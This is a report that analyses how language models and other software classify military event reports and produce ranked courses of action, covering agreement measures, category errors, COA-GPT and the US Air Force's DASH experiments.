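Later systems combine the two methods. The version of TnT-LLM in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) clusters the summaries first, then fills each batch from all the clusters in turn, which should help rare kinds of text reach the model early. It stops after three rounds without improvement. CLIMB builds taxonomies of occupations from job advertisements. It clusters the texts, has language models name the narrowest categories, and then builds the broader levels above them. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) tests both systems on software engineering data for which researchers had already made taxonomies by hand.

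TnT-LLM's results come from conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, fewer than 0.5 percent of which ended up in "Other". Vague categories make such high coverage easy to achieve. A taxonomy of war reports could reach 100 percent with one category called "military activity". The accuracy test was also fairly easy, because raters chose the better fit between the assigned category and a random one from the same list, and so rarely had to choose between close neighbours. The taxonomies were only partly model-built, since the researchers chose the number of categories (10 for users' aims and 25 for topics), wrote the instruction on what the taxonomy was for, and edited the final lists by hand before using them.

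DARPA's KAIROS programme had a more military goal. It aimed to build software that could recognise and forecast complex events using schemas, which are outlines of how such events usually unfold. A schema for a car bombing might run from buying materials to building the device, driving it to the target and detonating it. *The Future is not One-dimensional* (2021) used Wikipedia articles about four kinds of bomb attack. Extraction software turned the articles into graphs of linked events, and a model learned the common patterns. The extraction software relied on a fixed KAIROS ontology of 67 event types, 24 entity types and 46 relation types, so the model learned the typical sequence of events using categories that people had already chosen.

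It is hard to tell how good such schemas are. *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction* (2022) had judges compare machine-made schemas with human ones for events such as bombings and invasions. Graduate students wrote the human schemas from common sense, which is a weak standard for events such as invasions. Other researchers kept people involved in building schemas. *Human-in-the-Loop Schema Induction* (2023) rejects full automation in favour of a four-stage process with human input. *SCI 3.0* (2024) presents a tool for editing schemas and notes that an automatically built library "almost always requires further refinement".

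### How to measure agreement

Researchers usually test a coder, whether a person or a program, by comparing its labels with somebody else's. The simplest measure is the share of texts on which the two agree, but this can be high by chance when one category is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

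ConfliBERT, for example, is a small language model that researchers trained on 33.7 gigabytes of text about politics and conflict. *ConfliBERT* (Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with expert coders on 322 BBC articles. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these counts.

| | Experts: conflict | Experts: not conflict | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ConfliBERT: conflict | 49 | 42 | 91 |
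| ConfliBERT: not conflict | 4 | 227 | 231 |
| Total | 53 | 269 | 322 |

ConfliBERT's labels match the experts' on 49 + 227 = 276 of the 322 articles, so *p*ₒ is 0.857. By chance, both labels would be "conflict" for (91/322) × (53/322) of the articles and "not conflict" for (231/322) × (269/322), so *p*ₑ is 0.646. Kappa is therefore 0.211 / 0.354, or about 0.60.

Google's general-purpose model Gemma 2 labelled every article "not conflict", so it missed every article about conflict. It still agreed with the experts 84 percent of the time, almost as often as ConfliBERT, but its kappa was 0. An officer who saw only the two agreement rates would think the models were nearly interchangeable.

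By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 indicates moderate agreement, and one above 0.6 indicates substantial agreement. When Wan and colleagues labelled 400 chats, GPT-4's kappa with the majority of human coders was 0.57 for users' aims and 0.70 for topics, slightly higher than the coders' average with one another. But when the task was to list every category that applied, GPT-4's kappa fell to 0.27 and 0.10 because it added too many categories. Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy, since two coders who make the same mistakes can agree perfectly.

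### Specialised and general models against human coders

Several researchers have compared models trained on a particular coding scheme with general models given only instructions. Brandt and colleagues used nine types of attack from the Global Terrorism Database. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, used ACLED's six event types for Nigeria and Cameroon. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, used 12 types of political violence in Pakistan. The scores below use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row. Macro F1 is an average of the categories' F1 scores that gives every category equal weight, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common ones.

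| Test | Texts | Measure | General models, no training on the scheme | Models trained on the scheme |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Brandt and colleagues | 37,709 | Macro F1 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Muki and Owolabi | 2,000 | Accuracy | 62–79% | 94–97% |
| Halterman and Keith | About 4,500 | Weighted F1 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.81–0.82 |

Training on the scheme seems to matter more than the kind of model. In the terrorism test, ConfliBERT scored 0.79 and Meta's general model Llama only 0.11, but versions of Llama trained on the same database reached 0.71 and 0.75. ConfliBERT's clearest remaining advantage was that it ran about 760 times as fast as the largest general model in the test. The models without this training undercounted bombings and were erratic on rare events such as hijackings, so their running totals drifted from the human count year after year.

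All the general models in the table are small by current standards. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, report much better results for newer ones. They had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label texts from 14 published political science studies, using the same codebooks as three human coders. The recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. They also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the humans, and clarifying a vague codebook improved agreement for both models and humans. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) similarly found that the best models agreed with a standard set by two experts 87 to 93 percent of the time.

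This is good evidence that a current model can replace a careful human coder on many simple tasks. But each task in Nakamura and colleagues' main test was a yes-or-no question, which is easier than choosing among 15 similar categories. The three human coders were the researchers themselves. They also wrote the main codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, although the results held up with three original codebooks. None of the studies above used reports that soldiers typed under fire.

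### Do models follow the definitions?

A model can choose the right label without following the codebook because the label's ordinary meaning happens to fit. Such a model can mislabel events when the codebook uses a word in an unusual way. Halterman and Keith point out that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, includes rallies in support of a person, while CAMEO excludes them from "protest". A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "protest" will label these rallies the same way under both schemes, so its data will be wrong for at least one.

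They tested this in several ways on open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they swapped the categories' names, so that a model following the definitions would have to use familiar words in unfamiliar ways, and scores dropped. In another, they added a rule that a category did not apply if the text mentioned an elephant, then added an elephant to some of the texts. A model passed only if it answered correctly in all four combinations, with and without the rule and with and without the elephant, and the models did poorly. They also removed parts of the codebook one at a time. Once the examples and clarifications were gone, one model did better without the definitions than with them.

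He and colleagues found similarly mixed results with PLOVER. Four small models averaged a macro F1 of 0.457 when they were given only the category names, and 0.633 with a codebook of definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But when the researchers reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing the wording, 21 percent of the labels changed. Two brigades using the same model and the same rules in a different order could therefore disagree on about one report in five. A standard accuracy test would have missed the problem, because overall accuracy barely changed (61.9 percent before and 62.5 after).

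The researchers also tried swapping the names of PLOVER's categories, and scores fell below 0.2. That result is less informative because parts of the instructions still used the old names, which may have confused the models.

An older system scored a macro F1 of 0.824, much higher than any of these models. Its developers turned the codebook into short statements, for example that one side threatened the other, and a model judged whether the text implied each one. A fixed decision tree then determined whether the event had happened, was only a promise, or had stopped. For a military taxonomy, this suggests writing the most important rules into the program rather than relying on a model to follow them.

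Both sets of experiments used small models, so the largest current models may not fail in the same ways. Nakamura and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. Their models could have agreed closely with human coders because they followed the definitions, or because they and the coders shared an everyday idea of each label.

### Errors that come from the categories

Some errors would remain even if a model applied every definition perfectly. The most common is forced choice, in which the model must pick a listed category even when none fits. A typical classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one across the listed categories. If the only causes listed for a broken bridge are artillery, air strike and mine, the screen may show "artillery, 70 percent" for a bridge that collapsed under too much weight. Halterman and Keith's instructions to their models had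 the same effect, because the models had to choose the best match from a fixed list of labels.

A taxonomy needs an "unknown" label for reports that don't contain enough information to classify the event, and a separate "other" label for events that are clear but fit no category. If a system combines the two, its users can't tell from the label counts whether the reports or the categories need improving.

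Labels can also imply hostile intent. If the only categories for activity beside a road are "laying a bomb", "preparing an ambush" and "reconnaissance", the software will label a farmer digging a ditch at dawn as a threat whichever one it picks. Schemas add to the risk, because software that has detected one step of a typical bombing may treat the next steps as likely. Mislabelling is even more serious when the label applies to a person, as it does in the Israeli system Lavender. A neutral category such as "digging, purpose unknown" is easy to add and keeps the observation separate from any inference about intent.

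Muki and Owolabi's test shows that models can make one-sided errors. Gemma labelled about 18 percent of battles between armed groups as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. At that rate, a region with 500 battles and 100 attacks on civilians would appear to have about 190 attacks on civilians. Adding phrases that made an actor sound illegitimate also changed up to two thirds of the general models' labels in Cameroon and one third in Nigeria. This is worrying for military use because soldiers' reports often describe the enemy in such terms.

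Training on ACLED's data almost eliminated the effect of this wording on the models, but they still treated the two sides differently. In Nigeria, they were 36.5 percent more likely to treat violence as legitimate when the actor belonged to the state, even in the same tactical situation. A headquarters that trained a model on its own past reports might well give it a similar bias in favour of its own side.

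New tactics are hard to classify because event taxonomies describe past wars. The bombing data used for KAIROS listed drone strikes as a type of improvised explosive device, alongside car bombs and suicide bombs. A drone strike in Pakistan could fit the definition of an assassination unless the model was also given the separate category for drone assassinations. Tests often miss this problem. Brandt and colleagues trained ConfliBERT on attacks up to 2016 and tested it on later ones, and *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) splits the same data by date because real users have to code new events. Splitting by date is better than splitting at random, but it only measures how well a model sorts new events into existing categories, not whether a category is missing.

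When staff do add a category in the middle of a war, the new counts are no longer comparable with those from earlier months. Suppose a headquarters records 100 "artillery strikes" in May, of which 40 were really grenades dropped by drones. In June it adds "drone strike" to the list and records 70 artillery strikes and 50 drone strikes. The chart now shows artillery strikes falling by 30 percent, when they rose from 60 to 70. A commander might conclude that the enemy was running short of shells.

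Staff can fix this by recoding the May reports, but only if someone has kept the original texts. If there are too many to recode, staff can code one month of reports under both versions of the taxonomy and use the results to adjust the earlier totals. Each record's provenance should also include the version of the taxonomy and the instructions used to label it, since changing either can shift the counts. *EvoTaxo* (2026) addresses how to build and update taxonomies for streams of social media posts, where topics also change quickly.

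### Fixed, induced or mixed

A fixed taxonomy lets a commander compare this month with last year and one brigade with another. Lawyers and allies can read its rules before anybody relies on them, and developers can measure a model against it. But a taxonomy takes experts a long time to write, and it is weakest when the enemy does something new.

An induced taxonomy, which a model builds from the data, is quick to produce and can reveal patterns nobody was looking for, but it may differ from run to run. Wan and colleagues ran TnT-LLM ten times and kept the best result. That is sensible for studying chatbot users, but in an army, two headquarters with similar reports could end up with categories that don't match. The categories also depend on what the reports contain. If patrols rarely write about damage to homes, a model is unlikely to propose a category for it, even if the commander needs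 one.

A mixed scheme makes the most sense for a headquarters. People would set the upper-level categories and any distinction on which the law or a commander's authority depends, such as that between civilian and military objects. A model would regularly search the reports filed under "other" for similar groups and propose new lower-level categories. If it found 60 reports of drones waiting on the ground beside a supply road, for example, an analyst would read a sample, decide whether this was a new tactic, write a definition with examples of what to include and exclude, and test it on reports the model had not seen.

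The evidence for this mixed scheme is indirect. TnT-LLM and the papers on the schema tools all found a use for human editing, and models have done better at applying categories than at inventing them, but none of these studies compared the three approaches on military reports. The scheme also depends on someone having time to review the proposals. A badly drawn category affects every report filed under it, not just one record as a wrong label does, so the person who approves a new category should have at least as much authority as the people who will use the resulting counts to plan.

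## How does a system turn the record into ranked options?

To recommend a road for a convoy, software needs more than a record of past attacks. It also needs a set of possible plans, a way to predict how each would turn out, and a rule for comparing the results. Developers use three main methods. An optimiser picks the plan that scores best on a formula someone has written. A simulator tests each plan against a model of the enemy. A language model drafts plans as text from the mission, military doctrine and the current picture of the battlefield. Many systems combine these methods, and a mistake in the record can affect the recommendation through any of them.

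### Optimising against a stated objective

Suppose a headquarters has to send supplies to a brigade, and two roads lead there. The planners score each road with a simple formula, in which lower is better:

score = hours of travel + 20 × chance of attack

| Route | Travel time | Chance of attack | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North | 2 hours | 10% | 2 + 20 × 0.10 = 4.0 |
| South | 3 hours | 4% | 3 + 20 × 0.04 = 3.8 |

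The software therefore advises South.

Every optimiser needs a set of available choices, an objective (here the score), data, and constraints that rule some plans out. A 60-tonne load cannot take a road over a bridge with a 40-tonne limit, however well that route would score. Errors in constraints are hard to notice. If the software links a report to the wrong bridge at Karsk and uses that bridge's load limit, it may drop a usable route before scoring it, and the commander will never see that route.

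A real road network has thousands of segments, too many to compare by hand. Software gives each segment a score, its travel time plus 20 times the chance of attack there, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total without listing every route. Adding the chances gives a good estimate of the chance of at least one attack only when they are small. For two independent segments at 5 percent each, that chance is 9.75 percent, close to the 10 percent that addition gives. At 50 percent each, it is 75 percent, but addition gives 100.

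Optimisers are fast and repeatable, and for many problems developers can prove that no other plan has a better score. But the proof is only as useful as the formula used to calculate that score. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that optimising only for enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating the fallacies of attrition warfare.

The convoy formula also assigns each road a fixed chance of attack. If every convoy takes South because the software recommends it, the enemy will probably notice and move.

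### Searching with a simulated enemy

Suppose instead that the enemy has one ambush team, which can watch one road at a time and attacks 20 percent of the convoys on the road it is watching. The same formula now gives four possible scores.

| | Enemy watches North | Enemy watches South |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convoy takes North | 6 | 2 |
| Convoy takes South | 3 | 7 |

If the convoys always take the same road, the enemy learns to watch it, and every trip scores 6 on North or 7 on South. Tossing a coin before each trip lowers the average to 4.5 whichever road the enemy watches, and no other mix does better against an enemy who knows the odds. A ranked list of roads can't express this plan, which works by being unpredictable.

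A battle has far too many possible moves to list in a table, so a simulator plays it out in steps. The software applies one side's actions, chooses the enemy's reply, uses random numbers to decide which shots hit, and updates positions, damage and ammunition. It runs the battle many times and averages the results. CADET did a simpler version of this by answering each friendly move with an expected enemy reaction. A simulator needs the same inputs as the optimiser, plus rules for movement and combat and a model of how the enemy makes choices.

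Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe a recent system for planning air attacks on a defended target. One software agent proposes routes and keeps only the most promising few. Others estimate each route's chance of success, losses and time, and write timed orders for the aircraft. A rule-based checker sends back any plan that breaks a limit, such as the ammunition available. The simulator then runs the finished plans and ranks them by a score:

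plan score = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × losses and ammunition used − λ₃ × deviation from the planned path

The λs are weights that somebody has to choose, like the 20 in the convoy formula.

The choice of simulated enemy can matter even more. In the easier of two scenarios, plans by the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 67 percent of the time when another general model, GLM-5, controlled the defenders. They succeeded 7 percent of the time against a simpler opponent, and 4 percent against one that the researchers had trained to predict the aircraft's paths. A commander who sees "67 percent chance of success" needs to know which simulated enemy the plan was tested against. The researchers didn't compare any of these opponents with a real air defence force, so the toughest one isn't necessarily the most realistic.

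### Drafting with a language model

A language model can draft a plan without a scoring formula or a combat model. It needs a description of the mission, the relevant doctrine, the position of the forces and the format for the answer. It writes the plan as text, so it can work with goals that nobody has turned into numbers, such as keeping a town's market road open. But an officer has no scoring weights to inspect. How much delay the plan allows for a safer road depends on the model's training and the wording of the request, and staff can find out only by trying different requests.

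The answers may also vary when the facts stay the same. Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. They add that logistics tasks such as route planning would require connecting the model to other tools. A headquarters could, for example, use the model to interpret the request and an optimiser to calculate the route.

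The model can also lose the uncertainty in the record. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone drafts options. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief, which another model graded against a checklist written by experts. Some checklist items described specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the brief about known facts, the models made the listed mistakes 44 percent of the time. That figure is rough, because the human experts who checked a sample often disagreed on this kind of item. Still, a record that marks the Karsk bridge as "disputed" could easily lead to a plan that assumes it is closed.

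### COA-GPT, an early example

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the best-documented early system for drafting courses of action with a language model. The system, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that could read images. Both models are now old, but the paper reproduces the instructions given to them in unusual detail.

The standing instructions told the model that it was a military commander's assistant and had to give every friendly unit an order. It could use only two commands. One sent a unit to a point on the map and had it fight any enemy on the way, and the other sent it to attack a particular enemy unit. The instructions also included a template for the answer and a few sentences of doctrine that named six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones without explaining how to carry them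 out.

A second prompt described the situation. The mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The terrain description gave the coordinates of four bridges. A data file listed the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. The model therefore worked from a perfect record, and the experiment did not test plans made from a record with duplicates, gaps or a misplaced bridge.

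A commander could view the plan as a map with arrows and a short summary, type a comment and receive a revised version. In the experiment, the researchers gave the same two comments on every plan that received feedback. The first told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split the remaining ground forces into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. These comments contain a good deal of tactical planning, so any improvement after them is partly the researchers' work.

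The researchers tested COA-GPT in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game that the Army had modified to resemble a real battle. In the test, 16 friendly units faced 17 enemy units. The game's built-in AI kept the enemy ground units in fixed positions around the crossings and flew an aviation unit on a set patrol. The researchers compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn points.

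| Method | Control during the battle | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | One order per unit at the start | Seconds to write a plan |
| Reinforcement learning | Continuous | Training in the game |
| Reinforcement learning with graded practice from one human demonstration | Continuous | 112,000 simulated battles |
| Human expert | Continuous, by mouse and keyboard | None reported |

A side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each of its own units destroyed. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. The human expert played the scenario 15 times. Even without feedback, the text-only version averaged more points than any of the reinforcement learning programs, and the version that also received a map image averaged about the same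 as those programs. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version averaged 3.4 percent less than the human expert.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because it couldn't change its orders during the battle. The scoring made such losses easy to offset, so two plans could score the same even if a commander would be unlikely to consider them equal. For example, a plan that gets 12 units across, destroys 12 enemy units and loses 2 of its own scores 220, and so does one that gets 16 across, destroys 15 and loses 9.

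The 50 runs per version are weaker evidence than they appear, because the game is mostly deterministic and running a plan again adds little. The results rest on five plans per version, one map and a passive enemy. The experiment shows that a general model could quickly write orders that a simulator could carry out, and could revise them on request. It didn't test whether the model could rank alternatives, because the prompt asked for a single plan.

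The Army is still developing COA-GPT. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an article from the US military's media service, describes its use in a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders could now direct it by drawing on a shared map. The article is the Army's own account and reports no measurements of plan quality. Newer products are also marketed on their speed. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software.

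### A design for the whole planning process

COA-GPT started with a finished picture of the battlefield. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a system that would also build that picture. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. Their design follows the steps of military doctrine:

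1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, the purpose and the constraints. It also infers tasks that the order doesn't state, such as securing the road to a hill that the unit has to take.
2. Separate models process images, speech, text and sensor readings, and the system merges the results.
3. The system maps the terrain in layers, such as roads, rivers and high ground, and adds the weather.
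4. A generative model estimates where undetected enemy units are. If enemy doctrine places artillery behind hills, for example, the model looks for a suitable hill. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.
5. The system generates several possible enemy plans and selects the most likely.
6. It generates several friendly plans and simulates each one against that enemy plan.
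7. It compares their chances of success, expected damage and reliability, then recommends one. The commander makes the decision.

The dashed lines are a good idea, but the simulation's results must also distinguish observed from inferred positions. If the system reports only a "70 percent chance of success", the commander can't tell how much of that estimate depends on guns nobody has seen. An enemy who departs from doctrine could have placed those guns beside the recommended road.

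Testing only against the most likely enemy plan can also put the wrong option first. Suppose Plan A succeeds 80 percent of the time against that enemy plan but 10 percent against the alternative, while Plan B succeeds 65 and 60 percent of the time. If there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy follows the likely plan, A's overall chance of success is 52 percent and B's is 63 percent. The proposed simulation would still rank A first. Park and colleagues also suggest that one model could generate both sides' plans if it were trained on enemy doctrine. A tactic missing from its training data would then be missing from both sides of the simulation.

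This is a proposal, and the paper reports no tests of it or of its claim that current AI can generate all possible options, given suitable data. The researchers leave validation to future work.

### What the convoy scores hide

In the convoy example, suppose the 10 percent for North comes from 20 attack reports over 200 trips, and the 4 percent for South from 4 reports over 100 trips. An analyst then discovers that half the North reports were duplicates. North's true attack rate is 5 percent, so its score falls to 2 + 20 × 0.05 = 3.0 and the system now recommends North instead of South. Even if no convoy had ever been attacked on South, its three-hour travel time would give it a score of 3.0, which only ties with North.

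A smaller error would have been enough. Two duplicate reports would have produced a tie at 3.8, and three would have put North ahead at 3.7. But the original screen showed only that South was better, not that so few reports could change the ranking.

The advice also depended on the weight of 20, which means that the planners would accept a 20-hour delay to avoid a certain attack, or 12 minutes to avoid each percentage point of risk. That might suit a convoy of fuel trucks but be far too low for one of ambulances. With the original data, the formula favours North at any weight below about 16.7, so a planner who chose 15 would have been advised to take North on the same evidence. With the duplicates removed, it favours South only if the weight is above 100. The corrected advice is therefore much less sensitive to the planners' values, though you can't see this from the scores alone. The formula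 also treats a single rifle shot and the destruction of the whole convoy the same, because both count as an attack.

The decimal point suggests more precision than the data support. If past trips are independent samples of the risk, the standard error of the original difference between the scores is about 0.6, three times the difference. It would be more honest to show the two roads as about equally risky and let the commander choose on other grounds, such as which road has better places to turn round.

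The age of the reports can matter as much as their number. Suppose all four attacks on South took place during the last 25 trips. The average for the whole period is still 4 percent, but the recent rate is 16 percent, which would raise South's score to 6.2. Someone has to decide how far back the software should count. An estimate from a short period reflects a change in the enemy's behaviour sooner, but it is less reliable because it is based on fewer trips. If the software uses a default period, the commander may not know that the ranking depends on this choice.

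### What a ranked list leaves out

A ranking compares only the plans on the list. Suppose a drone flying ahead of the convoy would add 15 minutes to the North route and cut the corrected risk from 5 percent to 2 percent. That plan would score 2.65, better than either road without a drone. But if the software generates options only by choosing a road, it will leave out the drone, waiting until dark and splitting the convoy. The commander may then believe that North is the best plan available, although the software compared it with only one other road.

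NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a similar choice in a product demonstration. An analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy unit, and the options include an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team. If a commander received only those three, nothing on the list would prompt them to consider whether to respond at all. Earlier in the demonstration, the analyst could request a drone for a closer look. Including "collect more information" in the final list would remind the commander that they can still do so. COA-GPT's plans were similarly restricted because neither of its two commands let a unit wait or hold its fire.

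Language models also leave out considerations within a plan. The best model in the test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got 62 percent of the checklist items right. Across the models, about 60 percent of the failures on required items were complete omissions, less than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements, and 28 percent couldn't be classified by the researchers' method. An officer who checks such a brief only for false statements could miss most of its problems. Human staffs leave things out too, and the test had no human briefs for comparison.

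The display can influence the choice even when all the facts are correct. A green box around South suggests that North is unacceptable, though the scores differ by only 0.2. "A 10 percent chance of attack" and "a 90 percent chance of getting through" describe the same risk, but people may react to them differently. Adding a West route that takes four hours and has a 6 percent chance of attack might make South look like the safe middle choice, even though West is both slower and more dangerous than South. A designer can reduce these effects by showing time and risk in separate columns, marking near-ties and describing every option in the same way.

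### When the explanation isn't the reason

If the headquarters adds a language model to explain the original choice of South, the model might write that South "avoids recent enemy activity and offers better cover". But the formula didn't include cover, and it counted old attacks the same as recent ones. The optimiser chose South because 3.8 is less than 4.0. A commander who believes the plausible explanation may stay with South even after the duplicates are found, since correcting them doesn't affect the claim about cover.

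Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, built a system in which a simulator produces the numbers and a language model writes a report on them with likely causes and recommendations. Three people and three other language models graded the reports. Accuracy of the data analysis and practicality each counted for 30 percent of the grade, and completeness and attractive layout for 20 percent each. The reports scored well, but the researchers describe no separate test of whether the stated causes were the real ones. They could have tested this by changing only the supposed cause in the simulator and seeing whether the outcome changed.

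The problem remains when a single language model writes both the plan and the reasons for it. COA-GPT's template put an overview first, explaining why the plan was feasible, acceptable and suited to the mission, and the orders to individual units after it. Because a language model writes in sequence, it justified the plan before writing the details. Putting the explanation last would let the model refer to the actual orders, but it could still give reasons that had no effect on them. Staff can test a stated reason, such as the amount of cover, by changing it in the input and running the model again several times. If the recommendation never changes, that reason probably had little effect on it.

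An optimiser's choice is easier to explain accurately. In the original example, South gained 1.2 points for its lower risk and lost 1 for its extra hour, which left it ahead by 0.2. The software could print that calculation beside the recommendation and add when the advice would change, such as "South, unless the chance of attack on North is below 9 percent", so that an officer knows which number to check before the convoy leaves.

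## How good are machine-made options?

An option can be good in two senses. It can be valid, meaning that the forces could carry it out because the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapon works against the target and the rules permit the attack. It can also be better than the alternatives, which is much harder to test. There is little public evidence on military planning software, and most of it concerns validity. Park and colleagues note that security rules and commercial secrecy limit what outsiders can learn about how well complete planning systems perform.

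The US Air Force has published the most on how good machine-made options are, through experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for one step in the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas.

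### Three experiments in 2025

DASH-1, in April 2025, tested software for working out possible responses to something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the software, and American and Canadian battle managers tried it. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official Air Force account, that crews with the software made decisions seven times as fast on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

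The crews worked first without the software and then with it, on similar but not identical scenarios. Some of the gain could therefore have come from practice or from an easier second scenario. The Army's CADET trial in 2000 handled this better by having two groups swap methods.

DASH-2, in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target, and six companies and an Air Force team took part. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the official results. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance", and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90.

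Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, told reporters that the software wrote ten options in about eight seconds while human staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but that some of the software's options would not have worked. He describes the errors as subtle in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An officer who checked only the weapon's range and the type of target would have approved it.

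In DASH-3, held in September, humans and software had to produce complete courses of action. A plan for a bomber, for example, had to include a route, refuelling, jamming and the suppression of air defences. Six companies and an Air Force team again supplied the software, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced options in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. Humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met both criteria.

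The Air Force judged the options itself. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described several other limits of the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other unfamiliar fields. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put the operators under time pressure, and everyone used unclassified substitutes for the networks and weapons data they knew.

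People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile or jammer worked. The people often forgot parts of it. The company with the best system had reformatted all the data beforehand so its software could process them. The 48 percent therefore measures how people performed from memory on unfamiliar problems, not how an experienced staff performs at its normal job.

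### How much better?

The headline comparison is between the best of several systems and the typical human result. Picking the winner after the test exaggerates its quality, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. If seven systems each produce valid options 80 percent of the time, and judges grade 20 options from each, the top score will average about 91 percent, even though no system is better than the others. Such luck couldn't explain all of a 49-point gap, but it could easily explain part of it. The Air Force could have reduced this bias by publishing the average for all the systems or by retesting the winner on new problems.

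Weather is a larger gap in the evidence. The error that the general described in DASH-2 involved cloud, but the DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers added some effects by hand, such as closing an airfield or delaying a flight. It isn't clear that the software ever had to work out whether a sensor could see through cloud, so the 97 percent may be weak evidence that developers had fixed that kind of error. Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, but that doesn't rule out omissions such as failing to account for cloud.

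The DASH-2 finding that software was "on par" with humans is also weak, because about 20 problems are too few to establish equality. If humans and software each gave one answer per problem and about 70 percent of the answers were valid, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±28 percentage points. Having thousands of options doesn't solve this, since 300 answers to the same problem are likely to share the same mistake.

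These results all come from the organisation that runs the programme and wants to expand it. That doesn't make them false, and Ohlund was open about the caveats when a reporter asked. But the official DASH-3 article gave the 97 and 48 percent figures without explaining how unfamiliar the work was, and neither it nor Breaking Defense's report names the companies or gives the number of options graded.

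### How much faster?

The published speed figures range from 7 times to 400 times, partly because they measure different things.

| Experiment | Published figure | What it measures | Speed relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---:|
| DASH-1 | Sevenfold | Average decision time of crews with and without software | 7× |
| DASH-2 | 16-fold | Speed of machine recommendations | 16× |
| DASH-2 | 8 seconds against 16 minutes | Time to write a set of options | 120× |
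| DASH-2 | "400 times" | Time per option | 400× |
| DASH-3 | "Up to 90% faster" | Time to write recommendations | 10×, if this means 90 percent less time |
| DASH-3 | Under 1 minute against about 19 | Time to write courses of action | At least 19× |

Breaking Defense calculated the 400-fold figure from the general's numbers. Ten options in 8 seconds is 0.8 seconds each, while three in 16 minutes is 320 seconds each. Ohlund's 16-fold figure, quoted by Collins (2026) in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, can't refer to the same comparison. The two DASH-3 figures don't match either. A 90 percent cut from 19 minutes leaves 1.9 minutes, which is more than the "under one minute" in the same article.

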